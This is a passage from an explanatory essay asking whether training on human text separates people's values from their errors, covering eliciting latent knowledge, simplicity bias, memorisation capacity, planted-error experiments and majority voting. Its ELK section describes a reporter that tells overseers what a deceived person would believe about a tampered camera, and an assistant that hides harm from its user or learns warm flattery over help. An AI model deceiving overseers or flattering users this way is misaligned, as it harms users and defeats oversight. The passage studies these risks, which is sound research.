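|---|---|---|
| Horizon of about 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| Horizon of about 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless but learning simple ones might be feasible. It proposes that evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels, so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. If that compression was lossy, it would also explain why values seem inconsistent. The essay also suggests a test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's value judgements should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that. The essay expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

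Abbeel and Ng's bound gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, so it doesn't show that a system needs 21 billion. It also assumes that someone has already specified the features. And it guarantees only that the system will do about as well as the demonstrator, so a system learning from Ben could meet that standard by learning to eat the cake.

Critics in the discussion of the essay objected mainly that a concept can have few dimensions without having a short description. One commenter had pointed to experiments in which one or a few directions inside a network control whether it behaves badly across unrelated tasks. Another replied that a network probably also has a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one 16-bit number, because the number is useful only to a system that already has the concept. The first commenter accepted this and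 suggested measuring how much of the network's weights the concept occupies, which is at most 8 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters at one byte each.

A critic raised a similar objection to the genetic argument. The brain's built-in reward signals may well be simple, but a person's values also depend on a lifetime of experience, which is not. The length of the reward function therefore puts no useful limit on the length of the values. The critic thought that human values don't take up all of the brain's spare capacity, but didn't think they are particularly simple.

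For a text compressor, the elephant comparison is fairly encouraging. Writers mention elephants often enough that a long description of them saves more space than it takes up, and they mention regret, duty and temptation far more often.

### Translators and simulators

Even if a predictor contained exactly the right concept, asking it questions might not reveal that concept. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows it. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Its designers therefore add a second component, a reporter, which reads the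 system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

The designers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. The *human simulator* answers with what a person who saw the video would believe. The two reporters give the same answers when people's beliefs are right, but differ when the video deceives people, which is when the designers most need the truth.

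Human errors in the training answers make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and the translator doesn't, so training favours the simulator. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions and get 20 wrong in a predictable way. A description of their answers that uses the translator needs about 140 extra bits to record which 20 are wrong. With a million questions and the same error rate, it needs about 141,000 extra bits, so the simulator can be almost that much longer than the translator and still give a shorter total code length.

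The simulator may not be longer than the translator. The translator has to bridge a possibly wide gap between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while the simulator needs only a model of people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* examines a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, in the hope that a translator's answers would vary more. The proposal fails if the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. The simulator can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations consistent with the video.

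A language model's ordinary output already resembles the simulator's. When asked whether a purchase was a mistake, a model trained only to predict text will give the answer a person would probably write in that context. If people overlook anchoring, the answer will omit it too, even if the model represents the effect well enough to predict prices. Researchers can look for such representations inside the model instead of relying on its answers, but someone still has to tell them which representation to read.

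The difference matters most when an assistant makes plans. An assistant that chose the plan least likely to lead Anna to write "I shouldn't have" could succeed by keeping her from finding out what had gone wrong, just as the vault's system could succeed by giving the camera a false view. A translator would report the harm, whereas a simulator would report that Anna is satisfied.

Christiano and colleagues chose factual questions, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, whose answers don't depend on what anybody thinks. What Anna wants on reflection depends partly on what she would think, so for some questions about her values, the right reporter might be a simulation of Anna after long and well-informed thought. But the training answers come from people who have not done that thinking, so they favour a simulation of people as they are.

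As a practical measure, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters by different methods and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. This would be harder with values, since two reporters might give different answers about Anna only because they apply different standards. Even with perfect training answers, the translator and the simulator fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear which one gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, would find.

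## Do neural networks learn the simplest explanation of their data?

An ideal compressor would compare explanations by their length in bits, whereas gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the log loss. The log loss doesn't include the bits needed to describe the model. With enough training, large networks can memorise thousands of photographs whose labels are random and so follow no pattern. When the labels are correct, though, the same networks usually label new photographs well, so they must have learned more than a list of the training labels. Researchers call the tendency to learn simple functions *simplicity bias*. They still debate where it comes from and how closely it resembles a preference for short programs.

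### Why random weights give simple functions

Many settings of a network's weights produce the same function, meaning the same output for every input. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that simple functions have vastly more settings than complex ones, so weights chosen at random will usually produce a simple function.

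They started from a general bound in algorithmic information theory. If K̃(f) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, the probability P(f) that random weights produce f satisfies

log₂ P(f) ≤ b − a·K̃(f),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, just as each extra bit halves a program's weight in Solomonoff induction. The bound holds only if the rule that turns weights into functions is itself simple compared with the functions, and if many settings give the same function. Because it is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that any network favours simple functions, so Valle Pérez and colleagues ran an experiment.

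Their network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network could produce nearly all of them. The researchers set the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded the function the network computed each time. To estimate a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 answers in a row and applied a standard compression method that builds a dictionary of repeated patterns.

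Some functions appeared many times in the ten billion draws, and all the common ones were simple. If every function had been equally likely, the draws would almost certainly never have produced the same one twice. The frequencies followed a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the nth most common has 1/n of that probability. If the curve holds for even the rarest functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

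### From random weights to trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, gives similar results to drawing weights at random until they fit the data. For tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and classifying film reviews, they trained 10,000 or more networks from different starting weights until each one got every training example right. They counted how often the networks produced each labelling of the test examples, then estimated how often random weights that fitted the training examples would produce the same labelling.

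The two probabilities matched closely, so most of the bias towards simple functions seems to be present before training starts. The training method and its settings made smaller differences. The tasks had only two possible labels, and the estimates relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

These experiments could not rule out that some other property of the networks explained their success, because the strength of the simplicity bias hardly varied. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using networks whose neurons apply an S-shaped function called tanh. These networks have a weaker simplicity bias when their starting weights are larger. The researchers trained them on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with ordinary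 starting weights made far fewer errors than networks with starting weights eight times as large. Picking at random among all the functions that fitted the training examples was no better than guessing. When the target was very complex, every method did badly.

Even the large starting weights favoured simplicity, making the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which doubles with each extra bit of complexity. With ordinary weights, a function's probability roughly halves with each extra bit, which cancels the doubling. Solomonoff induction uses the same rate. In the preprint of the paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) say this resemblance may turn out to be "superficial or profound".

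The preprint also describes tests on handwritten digits. The researchers trained every network until it fitted all its examples, including any with wrong labels. When they mislabeled 25% or 50% of the training digits, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank.

In the example of 10,000 choices, a network that reproduces every choice must store the 2,860 bits that record the random slips in its weights, whereas an ideal compressor would keep those bits out of the model.

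### How much a language model can memorise

Language models train on so much text that they can't store all its random details. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much they can store. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so each sequence takes 704. The sequences contain no pattern that could shorten them, so any saving in code length under the trained model must come from memorisation.

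The total saving rose with the number of sequences and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

With real text, a model can also save bits by learning general patterns. To exclude those savings, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on much more text, and counted only the bits a model saved beyond what the reference model did. Suppose the reference model needs 12 bits to encode Anna's "smokign", and a smaller model trained on her messages needs three. By this measure, the smaller model has memorised nine bits about the typo. If it needed 12 bits or more, it would have memorised nothing about the typo.

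Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, at roughly 100,000 short passages, the model began to predict new text better and memorised individual passages less. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to rely on what the passages have in common.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could store about one bit for every 520 tokens. If Anna's messages came to a million tokens, an equal share would be about 1,900 bits, which leaves little room to store her typos. These estimates are rough because the capacity measurements covered models with at most 20 million parameters.

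Other measurements give lower capacities. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports between 0.5 and 1 for random sequences. In both, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute this. They trained one-layer models to store up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris is the capital of France". They tuned the training settings carefully and trained each model on every fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a model could store grew exponentially with its width, while the parameters they counted grew only with roughly the square of the width. That count leaves out the table of numbers that represents each name, which grew with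 the dataset and can also store information.

The same researchers found that models could store more when some facts followed from others, as "Ben is Anna's cousin" follows from "Anna is Ben's cousin". One would expect this of a compressor. They also cite an earlier study in which models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only one when it appeared 100 times. Most random slips appear once or twice in a large body of text, so a model will store few of them. But a bias that millions of people share appears constantly, so neither limited capacity nor too little repetition should keep a model from storing it.

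### Short programs that networks find hard

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Neural Redshift* that a network's simplicity bias depends on its design. They gave random weights to networks of many designs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, for example by how rapidly the output changed as the input varied.

| Feature of the network | Effect on the functions it produces |
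|---|---|
| ReLU neurons, which turn negative numbers into zero | Simple, whatever the depth or size of the weights |
| Tanh or sine neurons | More complex with larger weights or more layers |
| Connections that let signals skip a layer | Simpler |
| Rescaling of the signals in each layer | Removes the effect of larger weights |
| Multiplying signals together, as language models do | More complex |
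| More neurons in each layer | No effect |

An untrained copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, showed similar effects. With random weights, its output was fairly repetitive, and replacing its neurons' usual activation function with tanh or sine made the output more complex.

Simplicity for a network can differ greatly from program length. In another of their experiments, networks received a list of whole numbers, and the right answer depended on the remainder after dividing the sum by 10, 7 or 4. A one-line program can do this, and it is equally short for all three divisors. But with a smaller divisor, the answer switches back and forth more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the version with 10, but for the smaller divisors they failed on new examples, though they could fit the training examples perfectly. Some networks with other kinds of neurons solved all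 three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the networks' signals.

Description lengths are similar across programming languages because a translator can convert programs from one language to another, but training might never find the equivalent of a translator for a network. So Anna's values may not be easy for a network to learn, even if they have a short description.

### The learning coefficient

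Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, provides a measure of simplicity for models like neural networks. Imagine changing a trained network's weights slightly in every possible way, and keeping only the changes that raise the loss by less than ε. The volume of weight settings that remain is roughly proportional to

ε^λ,

where λ is the *learning coefficient* (unrelated to the penalty λ in Kaarel's proposal). A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost as well, so the weights need little precision.

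In a conventional statistical model with d parameters, each parameter affects the predictions differently, and λ is d/2. In a neural network, many changes to the weights have no effect or cancel one another out, so λ is lower. Unlike a parameter count, λ also depends on the data.

According to standard results in MDL theory, describing a model with d parameters that fits n pieces of data takes about (d/2) log n bits. These results assume that different parameter settings always give different predictions, which is false for neural networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) proves a version without this assumption. It constructs a two-part code whose total length exceeds the best possible by about λ log n bits. For a model with 1,000 parameters and a million pieces of data, the standard formula gives about 10,000 bits. If λ were 50, the new one would give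 about 1,000.

The coding scheme gives the shortest descriptions to the functions that the largest share of possible weight settings produce, so it builds in whatever bias the network's design has. The proof also assumes that the pieces of data are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces their source exactly, and neither assumption is true of a language model and human text.

The researchers then tested the link between λ and compression on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer permitted values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more permitted values, and the relationship was almost linear over much of training. This evidence is indirect because both quantities rise during training. The researchers also acknowledge that their estimates of λ depend on technical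 settings and probably differ from the true values.

Even an exact value of λ would not measure program length. Theorists can treat each symbol of a program as an adjustable parameter by giving it a small chance of being misread. A symbol that affects the output normally adds 1/2 to λ. The symbol adds at most 1/3 if the program still gives the right answer after misreading it once, and at most 1/4 if the program still does so after two misreadings. Of two equally long programs with the same output, the one that corrects reading errors can therefore have the lower λ. Theorists don't know whether gradient descent also tends to produce error-correcting solutions. A network with a low λ does not necessarily have a short description.

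### What networks learn first

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the learning coefficient to explain how a simple but less accurate solution can win for a time. In Bayesian learning from n examples, each solution has a score of about

nL + λ log n,

where L is its average loss, and the solution with the lowest score gets the most probability. A more accurate solution with a higher λ takes over only when n is large enough for the savings in loss to exceed the extra charge for complexity.

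If the learner in the example with 10,000 choices already has the value rule, and each further rule would raise λ by 50, it adopts the bias rule after about 1,800 choices, because that rule reduces the loss by about 0.3 bits per choice. The rule for the rare value matters in one choice in a thousand and reduces the loss by about 0.004 bits per choice, so the learner adopts it only after about 230,000 choices.

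Gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, but it also often moves from simpler solutions to more complex ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which small language models first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then longer phrases, and later how to match nested brackets. In another experiment they cite, models learning to fit lines to data first approached a general method with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a solution with a higher λ that relied on memorised training problems.

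*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a similar sequence for text. The models learned to fill in hidden characters in passages from Wikipedia. At first, their loss fell on both the training passages and new ones. Later it fell only on the training passages, and the models began to produce exact or nearly exact copies of their training text.

Morris and colleagues compared models trained on larger and larger datasets and found that memorisation came before generalisation. The Wikipedia experiment found the opposite order, but it followed models through training on a fixed dataset. Both results can hold, because a model can learn general patterns early in training and still have memorised a small dataset by the end.

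Stopping training early would therefore keep a network from learning many of Anna's typos, but it wouldn't separate her values from her errors. The network would probably learn about the Friday cigarettes long before it learned anything from her single message about life support.

### When the easy pattern is the wrong one

Simplicity bias can also lead a network to learn something other than what its designers intended. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a coloured band beside it. The correct answer was a number that rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour, so a network could work it out from either. Reading the colour is much simpler than recognising the digit. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures in which only the colour or only the digit still matched the answer.

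Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour, a superficial cue called a *shortcut feature*. Networks with a somewhat weaker bias did better with the digits, but weakening it further made them worse again. Mingard and colleagues also warn in their preprint that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find, citing *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Harshay Shah and others. A steeper penalty on complexity, such as the one Kaarel suggested for removing human errors, could make networks more likely to rely on shortcuts.

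*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. If a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution probably depends on a feature that happens to work in the training data and will fail elsewhere. One of the paper's proposals is to train a small network first and use it to detect shortcuts. This test could give false alarms for human values, because some things nearly everyone wants, such as avoiding pain, may also be easy to predict.

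Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the worry about shortcuts to human values, which may involve many special cases and subtle distinctions. A simpler rule could agree with those values on most of the training data. They add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone may make the problem worse, because it gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

Suppose designers train Anna's assistant on her ratings of its answers. She gives high ratings to answers that help her, and those answers also tend to be warm and to agree with her. A network can predict her ratings from tone by recognising a few phrases, whereas predicting them from helpfulness requires a model of what she wants. If she asks whether one cigarette at a wedding would really matter, an assistant that has learned the tone will warmly agree that it wouldn't.

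More data could correct this if helpfulness predicts Anna's ratings better than tone does, since with enough data the network would learn the more accurate explanation. But if the warm answers in the training data are always the helpful ones, tone predicts the ratings just as well, and more data like it won't help. Anna may also give high ratings to some flattering answers that don't help her. Then tone is part of the best explanation of her ratings, and an ideal compressor would include it too.

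### Which parts of the ideal argument survive

Language models don't learn most of the random errors in their training text, as the hopeful argument requires, provided the text far exceeds what they can store and doesn't repeat the same passages too often. But a small network trained until it fits every example learns the errors too.

A trained network may not find the shortest explanation of its data. An ideal compressor would use any short description of Anna's values, however hard it was to discover. Gradient descent finds explanations that suit the network's design, and something that usually accompanies her values, such as a pleasant tone, may be easier to learn than the values.

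The case for expecting systematic errors in the model depends much less on ideal compression. A network saves many bits by learning errors that are common and easy to predict, and it can learn them early, whether or not it ever finds a compact description of what people want.

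## What do networks learn from text that contains both right and wrong answers?

Anna's messages come without an answer key, so nobody can use them to check whether a network has told her errors apart from her wishes. In mathematics the right answers are known, so a researcher can write a training text in which half the solutions are wrong, decide how regular the mistakes are, and measure how much probability a trained network gives to the right answers. Krestnikov, whose reasoning about such texts supplied part of the hopeful argument, has done more than 500 training runs in experiments of this kind. The current version of the paper withdraws three claims from the first version because they didn't hold up under a better measurement.

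### A textbook with planted errors

Krestnikov trained networks, mostly transformers with 3.5 to 86 million parameters, from scratch on worked solutions to problems in arithmetic, factorisation, equations and calculus. In the main training text, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing marks which is which.

One problem asks for the simplest form of 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which is 2x + 15. The wrong solution may contain a *random error*, like Anna's typos, such as writing 2x + 11 in the last step. The errors in different problems are then unrelated. Or the solution may follow a *coherent* false rule, like Anna's Friday habit, that multiplies only the first term in a bracket. Then 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5, the answer becomes 2x + 5, and every problem of the same type goes wrong in the same way.

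### Why comparing pairs of answers misleads

The first version of the paper relied on *pair accuracy*, the percentage of problems in which the network gives the right answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This measure works when errors follow a coherent rule, which allows only one wrong answer per problem, but it misleads when errors are random. Suppose each problem has five possible wrong answers, and a network gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 10%. Pair accuracy is 100%, because the right answer is always more likely than any single wrong one. Yet the network is as likely to be wrong as right, just like the text it learned from.

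The current version therefore uses the *aggregate share*:

P(right answer) / [P(right answer) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)].

The program that plants the errors can list every wrong answer it might have produced, so Krestnikov can calculate this exactly. A network that only reproduces the frequencies in the text has a share of exactly 50%. It makes no difference whether the network has memorised the particular wrong answer in the text or spread its guesses over all the possible ones. With random errors, the two measures give very different results:

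| Parameters | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% |

Every network strongly favours the truth when measured by pair accuracy, but only the largest favours it when measured by aggregate share, and only by nine points. The small networks haven't fully learned the mathematics, so their low shares don't mean that they favour errors. When Krestnikov trained networks on error-free text in a related experiment, the share was 99.7% for the largest network but only 64.1% for the smallest, so a slight preference for the truth in a small network could go unnoticed.

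With a coherent false rule, the share of right answers was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and a shorter string tends to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. A second training text, in which each problem appears only once, gave similar results at 86 million parameters: 59.4% with random errors and 50.1% with a coherent rule.

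A compression-optimal predictor would not have even this nine-point preference for right answers. If half the solutions in a text are right, the shortest code gives right answers half the probability, whichever kind of error the text contains. Giving them 59% makes the code at least 0.02 bits longer per answer. The preference comes from the way networks learn, not from the goal of compression.

A predictor that gives right answers 50% of the probability can still produce mostly right answers, depending on how someone uses it. Krestnikov had the networks write out solutions to 500 problems, always taking the most probable next character. The 86-million-parameter networks solved 52.8% of the problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with errors that followed a coherent rule. Random errors split their half of the probability among different wrong answers, which can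 leave the right answer as the most probable one, while a coherent rule gives its whole half to a single wrong answer.

### When errors outnumber right answers

Networks favor the more common answer when the wrong answers follow a coherent rule. When the false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, the smallest networks gave its answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When it accounted for 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs.

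Random errors must be much more numerous to have this effect. Krestnikov put one, two or four different wrong solutions beside each right one, so a network that copied the frequencies would give the right answers shares of 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The measured shares were 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. The preference for the right answers did not shrink as the number of wrong solutions increased, although these figures come from only two training runs per condition.

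### Description length or predictability?

The hopeful argument suggests that a false system should lose more probability as its description gets longer. The first version of the paper reported this pattern, but the current version withdraws it after two tests. In the first test, the wrong solutions followed up to ten false rules, and the program picked one at random for each problem. Pair accuracy rose from 46.6% with one rule to 88.3% with ten, but the aggregate share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. In the second, the false rule used a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The shares at 86 million parameters were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so the longer rules lost no more probability than the shorter ones.

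The 55.6% result is also the only exception to the finding about coherent errors. A table with one constant is a single false rule, yet networks of every size gave the right answers more than half the probability. Krestnikov does not establish which property of the rule explains this.

A further experiment points to predictability instead. The problems were multiplications, and most of the wrong answers came from adding a number from a fixed table of ten. Krestnikov changed only how the text chose from the table. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the choice, and a network could learn this. The table gives the right answers' share on new problems, for larger networks of a more recent design:

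| How the text chooses the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a sum over all the numbers, which no network learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% | not tested |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | not tested |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.9% | 49.3% |

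In the first two rows, the wrong answers came from a somewhat larger set than the table of ten. At 474 million parameters, the right answers were about five points above 50% when the network couldn't predict which error would come, and about seven points below 50% when it could easily learn to predict the error. Anna's Friday lapses are more like the easy case.

The network gave the right answer roughly 43% of the probability and the wrong answer selected by the rule 23%, with the remaining 33% scattered over wrong answers that the rule would not have selected. The right answer therefore had 65% of the probability shared between it and the selected wrong answer, so the seven-point deficit doesn't prove that the network favoured the errors. The scattered probability shows that the network had learned the rule only in part, and it may also have been less sure of the multiplication. Krestnikov's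 data can't separate these explanations.

One experiment suggests that networks may be able to tell coherent errors from right answers. Krestnikov added steps that checked the results of a false rule against another kind of calculation, which raised pair accuracy in the smallest networks from 47.2% to 70.9%. A false rule can be internally consistent and still conflict with the rest of the text. But Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share in this experiment.

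The experiments are also limited because nearly all of them used synthetic mathematics, and the largest networks had about 3 billion parameters and made less than one full pass through their training text. The network's design may also matter, since an older design with 413 million parameters had a share of only 51.2% against random errors, compared with 56.8% for a newer one of almost the same size. Wikipedia passages gave a similar result for coherent errors, as the networks showed no preference for the originals when Krestnikov consistently replaced the names in half the passages. Random replacements allowed too many wrong versions to list, so the aggregate share was of no use for them.

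### Outperforming the people in the data

Researchers have long known that taking the most probable answer removes scattered errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from data with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still got over 90% of new digits right. The 100 random labels give each of the ten digits about ten labels, and the one correct label brings the right digit to about eleven. With enough data, a network can detect that difference.

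In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a general version for errors that are equally likely to produce any wrong label. With K possible labels and enough data, certain networks approach the best achievable accuracy as long as the proportion of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits, this limit is 90%, and about 89% of the labels in the digit experiment were wrong.

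The same effect can make an imitator better than everyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in transcripts of online chess games. They trained each network only on games between players below a certain rating. They then had the networks play the chess engine Stockfish at several values of a sampling setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, a network picks each continuation as often as its probability implies, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most probable one.

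At a temperature near 0, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed its sources. Zhang and colleagues proved that this must hold under simple assumptions. A perfect imitator at that temperature plays each move as often as the players do, so its average result equals theirs and can't exceed the best player's. The improvement at low temperature comes from how outputs are chosen, as with Krestnikov's written solutions. It was concentrated in a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions where a blunder would have badly hurt the player's chances.

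The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves vary less, and they measured less variety among those players in positions that occurred often. In their view, a player rated 1,000 plays roughly like one rated 1,500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the same is not true of a player rated 1,500 compared with one rated 2,000.

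### Three players vote

Choosing the most probable move amounts to holding a vote among the players. Suppose three players each find the right move in 70% of positions, and their errors are independent. At least two of them are right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although no player is right more than 70% of the time. If all three learned from the same faulty book and are always wrong at the same time, the vote is right only 70% of the time, and adding more such players does not improve it.

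Real players are somewhere in between. Suppose a fifth of positions contain a trap, where each player finds the right move only 10% of the time. In the other positions, each finds it 85% of the time, so the overall figure is still 70%.

| Players voting | Independent errors | Traps in a fifth of positions | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.7% | 70% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 70% |

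With traps, the vote can never do better than 80%. In the trap positions, a single player finds the right move one time in ten, while three players voting find it only about one time in 36. The assistant in the example of 10,000 choices had the same weakness, because it followed the bias every time.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general theorem that, as the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also uses how much a group's vote varies to calculate how many independent voters the group is equivalent to. This number is at most 1/γ, where γ is the correlation between two members' votes. In the example with traps, γ is about 0.43, so a crowd of any size is equivalent to no more than about 2.3 independent players.

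In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the models was right for 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more often among more accurate models, so using better models doesn't necessarily make a majority vote more accurate.

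### When somebody knows the answer

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) studied both independent and shared errors, using facts about fictional people and places. In one experiment, 100 simulated writers each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. A network trained on their writing got over 80% right when it always gave its most probable answer, because about a fifth of the writers would agree on the right town for someone's birthplace, while the rest would name many different towns. When the network sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual writers.

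For misconceptions that many people share, the researchers propose another mechanism, called skill selection, in which a network can surpass its sources if people write more about subjects they know well. With two writers, this requires that the one more likely to be right about a topic is also, on average, more likely to write about it. In the experiments, a network that learned from enough simulated specialists was almost always right, even when each specialist knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

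Skill selection could help with some of Anna's errors. Doctors write more about nicotine than most people do, and Anna writes more about her own wishes than anyone else does. But it only works if somebody knows the answer and writes it down, and perhaps nobody knows what the keyboard buyer would have paid without anchoring.

### Popular falsehoods in current models

A popular misconception is a coherent error that many people repeat, so a good predictor of human text should learn it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tested this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. In the first tests, the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models of that period tended to do worse, because they had learned the errors in their training text more accurately. Lin and colleagues expected that training models to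 do something other than imitate web text would improve truthfulness more than making them larger would.

The trend with size has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, notes that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable. In the new version, models choose between one true and one false answer, and current models come close to the human score.

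*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier picked out the true answers in that version with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. It used six surface features, such as length and the number of negations. Negations help because true answers to questions about myths often contain a "no" or a "not". A high score is therefore weaker evidence of truthfulness than it seems.

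Other tests had mixed results. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), language models misjudged 44.8% of statements about autism, compared with 36.2% for people, though the models included older ones such as GPT-4. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of over 28% for January 2026. But NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia.

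None of these tests isolates what a network learns from prediction. Developers train chatbots further after the prediction stage, partly to make them more accurate, and they could check the answers against what is known in medicine, history or physics. Many chatbots also search the web. The progress since 2021 is good evidence that developers can get truthful answers from a system that has learned popular falsehoods, but much weaker evidence that compression separated the truths from the falsehoods.

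### From right answers to preferences

The findings about random errors apply fairly well to human text. An assistant that writes the most probable continuation will rarely reproduce Anna's "smokign", for the same reason that Krestnikov's networks could solve problems despite scattered errors in their training text. But the experiments give little reason to expect a network to filter out her Friday habit.

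In all these experiments, somebody outside the network knew the right answer in advance. When half the solutions follow correct algebra and half follow a coherent false rule, swapping the names "right" and "wrong" changes neither the text nor the trained network. The researcher knows from mathematics which half is right. In chess, everyone agrees that the aim is to win, and Stockfish can score the moves by that aim. No such authority exists for Anna's choices about cigarettes, and there may be no settled fact about what she wants until she has thought it over. Any score for her choices would depend on a normative assumption.

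Voting has a different effect on preferences. Suppose 60% of the people in a text order coffee and 40% order tea. At a temperature near 0, a network that has no other information about a customer will always order coffee. Outvoting the minority improves chess play because the minority's moves are often mistakes, but the tea drinkers have made no mistake, so the network gets the order wrong for two customers in five. A predictor can avoid this by learning what each customer usually orders. But a predictor that learns enough about Anna to order her tea also learns her other habits, such as what she buys at the kiosk on Fridays.

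## Do language models represent what people want apart from what people say and do?

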